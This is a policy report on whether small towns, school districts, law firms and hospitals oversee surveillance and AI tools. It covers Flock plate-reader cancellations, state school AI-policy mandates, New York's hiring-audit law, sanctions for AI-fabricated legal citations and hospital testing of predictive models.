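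People of any politics could object to officers misusing the system. In August, the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) announced a collection of more than 140 cases, including some in which officers had used plate readers to stalk romantic interests. The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026) reports that prosecutors had charged several officers with crimes. Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, reports that two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, ended their contracts on the same day in August.

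A few places had their own scandal. Chandler, Arizona, left after an audit found misuse, and Chesterton, Indiana, left after appointing a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal. Most of the others reacted to events elsewhere. Sterling, Illinois, for example, cited growing misuse nationwide. It was reasonable to infer a local risk from misuse elsewhere, because the customers use the same system and many of them share data. A town could infer much less from a leak in another town's chatbot if the two used different products under different rules.

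Neighbours' decisions probably mattered too. In September, five agencies in and around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, jointly announced that they were leaving Flock after learning that other states had received their data. Springfield, Oregon, cancelled after revelations in neighbouring Eugene. WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026) describes how residents of nearby cities demanded the same when Oxford, Ohio, ended its contract. Richmond's mayor gave a more practical reason. A network effect had helped Flock grow, but the mayor said the system had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

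Wisconsin and Massachusetts have about 4 percent of the country's population but 54 of the 284 entries, or 19 percent. This could mean that towns there followed each other, that they all watched the same local news, or that Flock had sold more cameras there to begin with. Like the records of smoking rules, a list of dates isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

A common cause is easier to see in Florida and Texas. Florida's transportation department revoked permits for plate readers along state roads, and eight Florida governments on the list gave a change in state policy as their reason. Three in Texas mentioned the loss or freezing of state funds. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* dates both states' restrictions to the two weeks before September 8, so they can't have started the August wave, though they helped prolong it.

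Exits quadrupled between July and August, most likely because reports of misuse reached a wide audience just as enough towns had left to make leaving look normal. No single event explains the increase. Concerns about federal access were at least a year old by then, and people had been protesting for months.

### Small towns took part

At least 15 of the municipalities on the Institute's list had fewer than 5,000 residents at the 2020 census. Dutchtown has fewer than 200. Bandera and Sunset Valley in Texas, Greers Ferry in Arkansas and Nelson in Georgia all have fewer than 1,500. More than a quarter of the entries are counties, many of them rural. A lack of technical staff clearly didn't stop these small places from dropping their cameras. But the Institute doesn't list the towns that kept theirs, so readers can't use its list to compare the rates at which small places and cities dropped them.

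Objections from a few residents were sometimes enough to make officials act. Commissioners in Davidson County, North Carolina, ended their contract after 14 people spoke against the cameras at a hearing. Wylie, Texas, received a petition from 700 residents. The Signal reports that a constable in Hood County, Texas, announced he would cover the cameras himself until somebody removed them.

Some councils reversed themselves quickly. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, approved a contract and unanimously rescinded it the next day. Grafton, Massachusetts, cancelled a month after its cameras went into use. In such cases, opposition seems to have surfaced only after the decision. The ACLU's ordinance would have required the town to publish its plans 30 days before a hearing, so residents could have objected before anyone signed a contract.

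### After the cameras come down

Ending a contract takes one decision and a letter. Midland, Texas, gave 60 days' notice, and Manvel, Texas, gave 30. In many counties, the sheriff announced the end of the programme without a vote. Officials in Itasca County, Minnesota, called the cameras "easy money to cut". An oversight process takes staff time every year and saves no money, so it is much harder to ask a small council for one.

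Oxford's council considered a recommendation to keep the contract with added safeguards, then voted 6–1 to end it. Councilmember Bill Snavely told WYSU that the city had a very good police department and that the concern was how other departments would use the shared data. Hutto, Texas, gave a similar reason, that its own policy did not bind the partner agencies that could search its data. Barnstable, Massachusetts, decided 7–3 that new safeguards still "fell short".

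Changes by the vendor did not always keep a city from cancelling its contract. According to Fortune (2026), Santa Cruz, California, ended its contract with Flock even after the company told the city it had turned off its national search tool for California agencies and added filters to block searches related to immigration.

These councils had a point, because a local use policy can govern a town's own officers but is hard to enforce on outside police who search its data. Bridgewater, Virginia, left after journalists revealed that police around the country had searched the town's data millions of times. Checking one million searches at a minute each would take one employee about eight years of full-time work.

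Auditing a department's own searches is more realistic, but it still takes judgement. ABC News reports that the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85. Some of those were legitimate, including searches for homicide investigations and stolen vehicles, so somebody had to look up the case behind each one. An investigation at the University of Georgia's police department found that an IT employee with administrative access to the system had made 85 unauthorised searches. In a small department, the person with that access may be the only one available to do the audit.

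For a town without such capacity, switching the cameras off may be the most effective oversight available. Doing so removes the risk and requires no further work, but the town loses a tool that has helped police find stolen cars and suspects, and it is no better prepared for the next product.

Few of the places that cancelled seem to have adopted new rules afterwards. On the Institute's list, Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned plate readers altogether, and El Paso, Texas, barred city officials from deploying cameras again without council approval, a rule close to the first step of the ACLU's ordinance. Another four places were drafting or considering a ban, new policies or other reforms, bringing the total to seven out of 282. The true number is probably higher, since the Institute set out to record cancellations and not what followed them, but nothing in the entries suggests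 that hundreds of towns have begun to review their technology before buying it.

The Institute's list excludes governments that switched vendors, so it can't show how many of the places that left Flock bought a rival system. Five places on the list explicitly turned rivals down. Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its cameras and will not hire another company (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). Englewood, Colorado, and Pulaski County, Missouri, refused cameras from Axon, while Albany, California, and Princeton, Texas, rejected Motorola's.

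All of these decisions can be reversed. The security site breached.company argues that a new council or sheriff, or a well-timed local crime story, could bring the cameras back, and that only a statute lasts. It cites New Hampshire, where police must delete plate data within three minutes unless it matches an active investigation. An ordinance would also outlast a change of sheriff, but a later council could repeal it, and the experience of Yellow Springs suggests it could also remain in force but go unused.

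Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the only one of Fidler's 14 places on the Institute's list, so nearly all of the towns that left did so without one of these ordinances. The ordinances may still have made a difference, since some of the other 13 places may never have had a Flock contract, possibly because a strict review kept the cameras out.

The campaign against Flock also has not become a movement for rules on AI in general. Although Flock's cameras use AI, only one of the 284 stated reasons mentions it, from Avon, Colorado, where residents were worried about data security and the use of AI. Campaigners against Flock had a named company, a camera on a pole and a contract that a council could cancel, but they have none of these when an employee uses a free chatbot account.

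## What happens when a law requires small bodies to act?

Templates and model ordinances reach the governments that look for them. A mandate also covers those that don't, so in principle it could bring thousands of small bodies under a rule by a fixed date. American states have tried this mainly with school districts, many of which are very small.

### School boards with a deadline

Ohio's mandate, *Artificial intelligence policy* in the Ohio Revised Code, is two short paragraphs. One told the state education department to write a model AI policy by the end of 2025. The other requires every school district, community school (Ohio's term for a charter school) and STEM school to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026, and lets them adopt the state's model. The law doesn't exempt small districts, specify what a policy must contain, require reports or set a penalty. According to the Dayton Daily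 News, lawmakers also told the department to collect data on how schools use AI.

An Ohio school board can comply with one vote to adopt a model policy that somebody else wrote. *Ohio’s July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), an analysis by the law firm KJK, confirms that adopting the model policy word for word is enough. The policy calls for districts to vet vendors, protect students' personal information and set up a standing AI workgroup. Somebody has to do this work after the vote, and the policy has no enforcement mechanism.

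Ohio's model policy also leaves out questions that a small district is unlikely to think of. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that a school system had denied a dyslexic student an appropriate education, although the student had graduated with a 3.4 grade average. The student had dictated topics to a computer, had an AI program write the papers, and then ran them through a grammar checker. The court found that the tools hid an inability to read instead of helping to fix it. A district that adopted Ohio's model unchanged has nothing in its policy to warn teachers about this. KJK sells help with AI policies, so it has a reason to dwell on such gaps, but the court's ruling is binding on Ohio's schools.

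Columbus City Schools, a big-city district, adopted its own policy with a list of approved tools in March 2026. It made Microsoft Copilot its main AI service and did not authorise consumer ChatGPT for anything involving student data. Another district may have responded to the same law by only copying an existing policy.

Tennessee turned AI guidance into a legal duty two years before Ohio, though KJK calls Ohio the first state to do so. According to the Tennessee Department of Education's *2024 Legislative Report* (2024), a law effective March 11, 2024 required school boards and charter schools to adopt an AI policy, carry it out in the 2024–25 school year, and report to the state every year. AGORA's *Tennessee SB 1711 (Use of AI Technology by Students)* reproduces the clause requiring each report to include the policy and describe how the board will enforce it in the coming year.

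Tennessee's yearly question about enforcement is useful because it makes each board consider the subject at least once a year, and a state official could notice if 40 boards sent in the same paragraph. But the state gave boards only 112 days before the first report was due on July 1. Two weeks before that deadline, Tennessee Firefly (2024) quoted a district spokesman who said that a committee would meet in July to review the law and establish a policy.

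### Maryland sends help

Maryland's governor signed Senate Bill 720 on May 26, 2026, according to LegiScan's *MD SB720* (2026). The law requires far more of school systems than Ohio's does and gives them far more support. The Senate-amended version, the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026), requires each school system to have a policy in line with state guidance within 120 days of the guidance's release, to name a coordinator in its central office, and to use a state rubric (a scoring guide) when choosing AI tools. The state must write the guidance and the rubric and train teachers and school leaders.

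An amendment that matters a great deal for small bodies dropped the bill's certification of AI tools. The original bill had a university help the state evaluate tools every year and certify that they met its guidelines. Each school system now has to apply the rubric itself, and a university may help if asked. One central team could have checked a popular tutoring program once for everybody, but now every system that wants the program has to check it, whether or not its staff can judge the vendor's answers.

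The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), written for the House version of the bill, puts the state's cost at $610,123 in the first year, mostly for three new employees. That is about $25,000 for each of the state's 24 school systems. But much of the work, such as writing a rubric, doesn't grow with the number of districts. If Ohio spent the same sum, it would be spending about $1,000 for each of its roughly 600 districts.

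The local cost is harder to spread. Three of the school systems that the state's analysts consulted expected to hire AI specialists. Maryland can ask each school system for a coordinator because each one covers a whole county or the city of Baltimore and has a central office. In a rural district of 250 students, the coordinator would be the superintendent, who may also be the principal.

Florida's districts are county-sized too. WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026) reports that the state's Board of Education voted in September 2026 to require districts and charter schools to add AI rules to their internet safety policies. Schools already keep these policies, which should help the new rules last.

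### Who met the deadlines?

The closest thing to a compliance count in Ohio comes from the television station WHIO, which contacted 17 districts in its region well before the deadline. Eleven said they were already ahead of the requirement, but nobody checked the answers, and the 17 make up less than 3 percent of the state's districts. Ohio's law doesn't require districts to report that they have complied, so an official count would need a separate survey.

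Many Maryland school systems had AI policies before the law required them. Frederick County did not need to change anything, according to Nachman's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies* (2026). Other systems were still drafting theirs in late July, according to Evangelista's *Maryland school systems develop AI policies ahead of state deadline*. Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026) predicted that most systems would have to comply in September.

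Anne Arundel County, one of the state's larger systems, seems to have missed the date. Its board was discussing a draft in late October (Calefati, 2026, *Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI*), and in mid-November the superintendent was still holding community meetings before making any recommendations (Calefati, 2026, *Ban it or embrace it?*). Even if the 120 days began as late as July 6, when Nachman described the guidance as recently released, they ended on November 3. The county may have had an older document that satisfies the law. If it didn't, the delay came from parents and teachers who disagreed about AI in classrooms, and a small district that copied the state's text in June would look better on a compliance chart than a county that took time to consult them.

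Maryland's law requires a state panel, the AI Education Collaborative, to report by December 1, 2027, and every December after that, on topics including how widely schools have adopted the guidance. But the provisions that create the panel expire in May 2028, so only one report will be due unless lawmakers extend them. In September 2026, Conduit Street noted that the panel did not appear to have met.

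### Have mandates narrowed the gap between rich and poor districts?

The research organisation RAND has followed AI in American school districts since 2023. Its *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* drew on a nationally representative sample of 231 districts that autumn. By autumn 2024, the share of districts training teachers on AI had risen from 23 to 48 percent, according to K-12 Dive. In 2024, 67 percent of low-poverty districts offered training, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty ones. Another 26 percent of all districts planned to start during the school year, according to AI for Education's *New RAND Research Reveals Growing AI Training Gap*, but RAND did not expect those plans to close the gap between low- and high-poverty districts.

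Education Week (2025) cites an earlier RAND report in which 13 percent of principals in the highest-poverty schools said they had received guidance on AI, compared with about a quarter in lower-poverty schools.

The best recent source on written policies is *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026), which reports a survey of 1,254 principals conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. Ninety percent said their teachers had been using generative AI by June 2025, but 58 percent said no written policy was in place. In a different survey, quoted in Colleges4us' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*, 45 percent of principals reported a school or district policy in spring 2025. The questions and samples differ, but the results show no sign that schools or districts rushed to write policies between the two surveys.

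Campos and Singleton combined written policies, training, tools and several other measures into one index of how well a school has organised its use of AI. Schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower, by about a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of disadvantage. The difference is small, but it held up in several tests. The researchers offered randomly chosen principals more money to reply, and the gap was about the same among principals who needed paying and those who didn't, so differences in who answered the survey probably don't explain it.

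District size accounted for about 36 percent of the gap among traditional public schools. Adding spending per pupil to the model explained almost nothing more. A large district can write one policy and run one training course for 50 schools, while a district with one school has to do the same work for itself. The result is a correlation, but it fits the Maryland arithmetic. It suggests that sharing staff would help poor, small districts more than giving each one a little extra money.

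Charter schools scored lower still, by 0.23 to 0.33 standard deviations. Many have no district office to support them, which makes them some of the clearest examples of small deployers in education. Ohio, Tennessee and Florida included them in their mandates.

None of this shows whether mandates narrowed the gap. Tennessee's mandate was the only one of the four in force when the principals replied, and a national survey has too few respondents in any one state to measure the gap there. If respondents were distributed in proportion to population, about 44 of the 1,254 would be from Ohio. With 22 principals from richer schools and 22 from poorer ones, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The disadvantage gap was slightly larger when Campos and Singleton compared schools within the same state, so differences between states with and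 without mandates can't be the cause.

If every Ohio district obeyed the law, the gap between rich and poor districts in written policies would have closed on July 1, 2026. Training is a better measure, because Ohio's law doesn't require it and a district can't provide it just by voting to.

### Towns and firms as deployers

Texas passed two laws in 2025 that apply to local governments of every kind. House Bill 3512 adds AI to the yearly cybersecurity training that local employees and officials must already take if they use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. The requirement would cover a small town's clerk but not its road crew. The state certifies the courses, and local governments report that their people have finished them. A government that can't certify compliance risks losing certain state grants.

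Senate Bill 1964 requires the state's information department to write an ethics code and minimum standards for AI systems that affect important decisions, and requires local governments to adopt them. The code must cover human oversight, accuracy, disclosure, privacy and redress. A Texas town therefore doesn't have to draft anything, but it also can't adopt an empty policy, which Ohio allows. But adopting the code takes one vote, while the training takes about an hour of each person's time and leaves a record in that person's name.

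Whether Colorado's new AI laws cover a small public body depends partly on what its system does. Senate Bill 26-189 and House Bill 26-1263 set rules on transparency, notice, review and accountability that begin on January 1, 2027. The rules apply to developers and deployers of automated decision-making technology and to operators of public chatbots. Municipalities can fall into both groups, according to *Automated Decision-Making and Municipal Chatbots* (2026), a notice from CIRSA, a Colorado risk pool that has also written a checklist for its members. A town that puts a chatbot on its website may be an operator. A clerk who uses a private chatbot account to draft letters and then edits them is probably neither an operator nor a deployer, so the most common kind of AI use in small offices would fall outside both laws.

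Colorado's first broad AI law, which the legislature passed in 2024 and postponed before it took effect, excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from running a risk programme and writing impact assessments. To qualify, they had to use the system as its developer intended, not train it on their own data, and pass on to consumers any impact assessment the developer had given them.

The European Union's AI Act does not exempt small deployers, so a village council that uses software to decide on benefits has the same duties as a large city. Anyone who uses a high-risk system, for example to sort job applicants, grade students or decide on benefits, must follow the developer's instructions and put a trained person with real authority in charge of oversight. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, watch for problems and report serious incidents. Public bodies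 must also register the system and, before using it, assess its effects on people's rights.

The Act's relief for small firms mostly helps those that build AI, through simpler paperwork and easier access to supervised testing. Small deployers benefit mainly from lower fines. A large company that neglects a deployer's duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the limit is the lower of the two, which is €30,000 for a firm with a turnover of €1 million. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and education to December 2027, without reducing the work they require of small deployers, and extended some of the relief to mid-sized companies.

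| Mandate | What a small body has to do | Help and time | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, schools | Adopt any AI policy | A model policy, about six months ahead | None in the law |
| Tennessee, schools | Adopt a policy and carry it out | Under four months | Yearly report to the state with an enforcement plan |
| Maryland, schools | Adopt a policy, name a coordinator, score tools before choosing them | State guidance, a rubric and training, with 120 days to adopt | One statewide report in December 2027 |
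| Texas HB 3512, local governments | Train staff who regularly use computers | State-certified courses | Completion reports, with grants at stake |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Oversee, log, monitor and report | Lower fines for small firms, duties postponed to December 2027 | National authorities |

### The case for exempting small deployers

Some compliance work takes the same time whatever a body's size, so it takes up a larger share of a small body's hours. Suppose an impact assessment takes 40 hours. In a firm of 500 people, that is about one hour in 22,500 of the year's work. In an office of five, it is one in 225, and the owner would have to do it. A small firm facing a hundred times as much work per worker may give up a useful tool or, more likely, keep the tool and ignore the rule. Regulators know they can't inspect millions of businesses, and when nearly everybody breaks a law without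 consequence, people learn to ignore later laws too.

A deployer's small size, however, does not reduce the harm to the people its system affects. A tenant wrongly rejected by a faulty screening program loses the home whether the landlord has three employees or 3,000. Any threshold based on headcount would also exempt at least the 82 percent of small businesses that have no employees.

Headcount is a poor measure of risk. A staffing agency with 12 employees can run 20,000 applicants a year through a hiring tool, while a factory with 300 employees may screen only 50. Exemptions also give vendors less reason to show that their products work. If most of a vendor's customers don't need that evidence, the vendor has little reason to produce it, and the few small buyers who ask will get none.

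The case for exempting small bodies is stronger for documents than for duties to the person affected. An impact assessment by a five-person office will mostly repeat what the vendor told it, so the vendor might as well write one for all its customers, which was the assumption behind Colorado's 2024 law. But only the landlord, however small, is in a position to tell a tenant that software scored the application and to look at it again if the tenant objects, and neither task takes 40 hours.

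Federal policy could make some of these choices irrelevant. Maryland's legislative analysts describe a December 2025 executive order that aims to override state AI laws, directs agencies to penalise states that keep them, and calls for a draft federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. The order exempts states' own purchasing and use of AI from the proposed federal law, so rules for school districts and town halls look fairly safe. Colorado's rules for private deployers are at greater risk, and the order criticised the state's 2024 law by name.

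### Eighteen audits in New York

The best-studied AI mandate for deployers is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The law doesn't exempt small employers. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

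Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 had to publish anything, so the 18 audits can't be read as a compliance rate of under 5 percent. The law covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. An employer that posts no audit may use no such tool, may have decided that a manager's brief final review exempts the tool, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

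In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had relied largely on complaints and had received two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's complaint line were misdirected. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies.

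Job applicants rarely find out why they were turned down, and they can't complain about a tool they don't know about, which makes the total of two complaints less surprising. A regulator that waits for complaints will miss almost all violations. The review of the 32 companies shows that reviewers also need to know what to look for. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which should lead it to open more investigations on its own initiative. Employers who had reasonably concluded that nobody was checking would then face a higher chance of being investigated.

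New York is a large city with a consumer protection department and many lawyers. A state that requires 600 school districts or 2,000 townships to comply, but provides no one to check, will probably get worse results than New York did.

### Public registers

A register of algorithms is meant to make checking easier by making the information public. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened city registers in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in December 2022, voluntary at first. The national register now has more than a thousand entries. Ministries and large cities can file dozens each, so the total is a poor guide to whether a municipality of 15,000 people has filed anything. It would be more useful to know what share of the country's roughly 340 municipalities have at least one entry, broken down by population size.

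Even that figure would be hard to interpret, as in New York, because a small municipality with no entries may have no algorithms or may have unknowingly bought several as part of its benefits software.

Compulsory registration does not guarantee entries. Britain told its central government departments to publish records of the algorithms they use, yet in January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33. These departments have more staff than any small deployer, and publishing the records did not require them to change how a system worked.

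### A policy in the binder

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal rules because the people they depend on expect to see them. A school with the expected policies looks properly run, which helps it keep its funding and reputation whether or not the policies improve the teaching. Since the rules may get in the way of daily work, organisations keep the two apart, so a rule can exist without changing anything. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*. Managers avoid close inspection, and everyone assumes in good faith that everyone else is following the rules.

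An Ohio school board that adopts the state's model policy gets the whole benefit as soon as it votes, because it has then complied with the law and can show parents a policy. Even if no one is acting cynically, a teacher might paste a student's special education plan into a free chatbot the next morning. The board would still be compliant, and under the law as written no one would ask about it.

The theory of decoupling fits a one-clerk town less well. Decoupling usually means that one group keeps the rules while another does the work, but here the clerk-treasurer does both, and she knows whether she follows the policy. Paper compliance in an office that small comes mostly from a lack of time. More pressure from the state would not fix that, but assistance or a smaller demand might.

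Rules that exist only on paper can also be enforced later. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes an American elementary school where accountability rules existed mainly on paper until a new principal began to enforce them. Teachers used to running their own classrooms found the change deeply upsetting. An AI policy that exists only on paper is better than none because it gives a later superintendent or an angry parent something to enforce, though having one may also lead a board to think the matter is settled.

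What a rule requires probably matters less than whether an outsider can check that it was done. A training certificate has a name and a date, and an enforcement plan must at least have some content. An outsider can verify that a policy exists, but not learn from it what happens in the classroom. The work also has to fit the hours staff have, so Texas's addition to an existing course looks more promising for small bodies than Maryland's coordinator. So far this is a judgement based on how the laws are designed, because no one has compared what teachers or clerks do under each of them.

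An Ohio official could check whether teachers know their district's AI policy by picking 60 districts at random, phoning one teacher in each, and asking which AI tools the district allows and what teachers must not enter into them. At an hour per district, this would take a week and a half of work and estimate the share of districts whose teachers can answer to within about 12 percentage points. If school boards knew that the calls were coming every spring, some would probably tell their teachers about the policy.

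## Do professional bodies reach small law firms, clinics and businesses?

Lawyers are a good test of whether a professional body with real power can get oversight practices into small offices, because a lawyer who neglects a professional duty can lose the right to practise. A municipal league can only advise a town clerk-treasurer, who has no licence to lose over an AI policy. Hospital accreditors have less power than lawyers' professional bodies because many hospitals can choose whether to seek accreditation, and ordinary shops and building firms have no such body.

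### One duty for every lawyer

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. They had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about invented material, records their explanation that a limited research subscription had made federal cases hard to find. A large firm would probably have had a better subscription.

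On July 29, 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association of lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It applies lawyers' existing duties to the new tools, including competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts and supervision, according to UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*. Under the opinion, lawyers who manage a firm "must establish clear policies" on its use of generative AI, as quoted by the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026). How much a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. A solo lawyer has to write the policy, follow it and check the results alone.

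The states, not the ABA, have the power to discipline lawyers, and they adopt their own versions of the ABA's model rules. State bars have adapted the ABA's advice too, and some acted before the ABA did. California's bar published guidance in November 2023, Florida's issued an opinion in January 2024, and the Texas ethics committee followed in February 2025. The details differ, but a lawyer's responsibility for what she files is much older than AI, and it applies equally to a solo practitioner and a partner in a firm of 1,000.

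Some courts have added their own rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one state's new requirement that filings include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but decided against a certification rule for AI.

The problem persists even with specialist products. The same library cites research in which legal tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. In a 2026 federal appeal, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, which is sold to lawyers for this kind of work.

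### Who files invented citations?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. In each, a court or opposing lawyer found or suspected that AI had caused errors in a lawyer's filing. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50.4 percent were solo practices and 39.5 percent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers.

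Those shares mean little unless we know what share of all lawyers work in small firms. If 90 percent of lawyers worked in small firms, the result would be what chance predicts. The American Bar Foundation's figures for 2005 are old but allow a rough comparison, although their small-firm category stops at 20 lawyers instead of 25.

| Practice | Firms in Pfefferkorn's sample | Share of sample | Share of private-practice lawyers, 2005 |
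|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 65 | 50% | 49% |
| Small firm | 51 | 40% | 26% |
| Larger firm | 11 | 9% | 26% |
| Government | 2 | 2% | – |

Solo lawyers appear about in proportion to their numbers. Per head, though, they appear about three times as often as lawyers at larger firms, and lawyers at small firms appear between four and five times as often as those at larger firms. Larger firms have colleagues and librarians who can catch a bad citation before it reaches a court. They also employ many lawyers who negotiate deals and rarely file anything in court, so part of the difference may be unrelated to checking.

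Counting firms instead of lawyers reverses the result. Of every 1,000 private lawyers in 2005, about 490 practiced alone, and about 260 worked at larger firms, of which there were at most 12. Larger firms made up under 3 percent of all firms but 9 percent of the sample, so each was more likely to appear than a solo practice. A regulator deciding which offices to visit would need the count by firm, but the count by lawyer is better for judging how careful individual lawyers are.

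No one seems to have repeated the analysis for 2026. Charlotin's database does not record firm size, so Pfefferkorn had to look up each firm and sometimes guess that a lawyer worked alone.

### Has the duty reduced the errors?

Recorded cases have risen steeply since the ABA's opinion. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

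Between 2025 and 2026, the number of lawyer entries in the database rose from about 4 a week to 9. That number depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how often those filings contain invented material, and how often a court notices and writes about it. If AI use and detection together grew faster than the number of entries, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented material fell. Both have surely grown, but nobody has measured either, so we can't tell from the database whether lawyers have become more careful.

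People who represent themselves in court provide a rough comparison, because they hold no licence and the ABA's opinion doesn't apply to them. Using the counts that Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took from the database on July 27, 2026, the two groups look much alike:

| | Entries in 2025 | Entries in 2026, to July 27 | Per week, 2025 | Per week, 2026 |
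|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 | 405 | 5.9 | 13.6 |

The weekly rate grew 2.2 times for lawyers and 2.3 times for people without a lawyer. If the professional duty were making a large difference, the lawyers' rate should have grown noticeably more slowly. The comparison is imperfect, since the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds and judges may watch one more closely than the other. But it is still evidence against the claim that the duty has already brought the problem under control.

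Many lawyers probably did not know that chatbots invent cases, or did not think it would happen to them. Pfefferkorn observes that some clearly never read the news stories about others who were caught. But ignorance can't explain why five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days. Pfefferkorn points instead to heavy caseloads, little support and personal troubles, which also make AI tools attractive to solo lawyers.

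Confirming that 20 cited cases exist might take 20 minutes, while reading them to see whether they support the argument could take most of a day. Courts mainly catch citations to cases that don't exist, which the quicker check can prevent.

### Fines, suspensions and opponents

Some penalties have been severe. In Oregon, a federal judge imposed about $110,000 on two lawyers over 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations, which Fortune (2026) called the largest such penalty in American legal history. A federal appeals court suspended other lawyers from practising before it for six months. Most cases end more mildly. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a dollar figure in 158. The median dollar figure was $3,000.

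The counts in Langham's article don't show penalties becoming more common, although the article describes a continuing crackdown. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19 percent) and 58 of 668 in the first seven months of 2026 (9 percent). Referrals for discipline fell from 11 to 3 percent. These figures include self-represented litigants, and some of the 2026 cases may still end in a penalty, so the drop is probably smaller than it looks.

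In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Pfefferkorn suggests it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention. A larger fine would give a solo lawyer a stronger reason to check citations, but no more time to do it. The Alabama Supreme Court addressed the lack of time more directly by requiring someone else to look at the work. After dismissing an appeal because of a lawyer's conduct, it barred the lawyer from filing there again without another lawyer's approval.

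Court cases also have an opposing lawyer with a strong reason to find mistakes. Bloomberg Government reports that opponents have learned to ask for payment for time spent contesting filings with fake citations. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that found the fake citations. Nobody is paid in a comparable way for finding errors in a town's water bills.

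Much of a solo lawyer's work never goes before an opposing lawyer, though. The wording of a will may go untested for 30 years, and a client who receives a letter of advice usually can't judge the law herself. The ABA's opinion covers this work too, but Charlotin's database is built from court decisions, so it would miss nearly all the mistakes lawyers make in it. Software may eventually take over the easiest part of checking filings, which is verifying citations. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson examine automating this for courts, which would treat a solo lawyer's brief and a large firm's alike.

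### Which hospitals test their AI?

Hospitals use AI models to predict, for example, which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A model that works well in a Boston teaching hospital may do worse in a rural one with older patients and different equipment. To check, a hospital has to compare the model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes.

Paige Nong and colleagues published the best-known study of how hospitals test predictive models in 2025, using a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested them locally for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to multi-hospital systems or built their own models (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough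 hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer round of the same survey, with separate figures for several kinds of hospital. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that had evaluated all or most of their models rose overall but not among independent hospitals.

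| Hospitals | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Tested accuracy, 2023 | Tested accuracy, 2024 | Tested for bias, 2023 | Tested for bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 63% | 74% | 45% | 60% |

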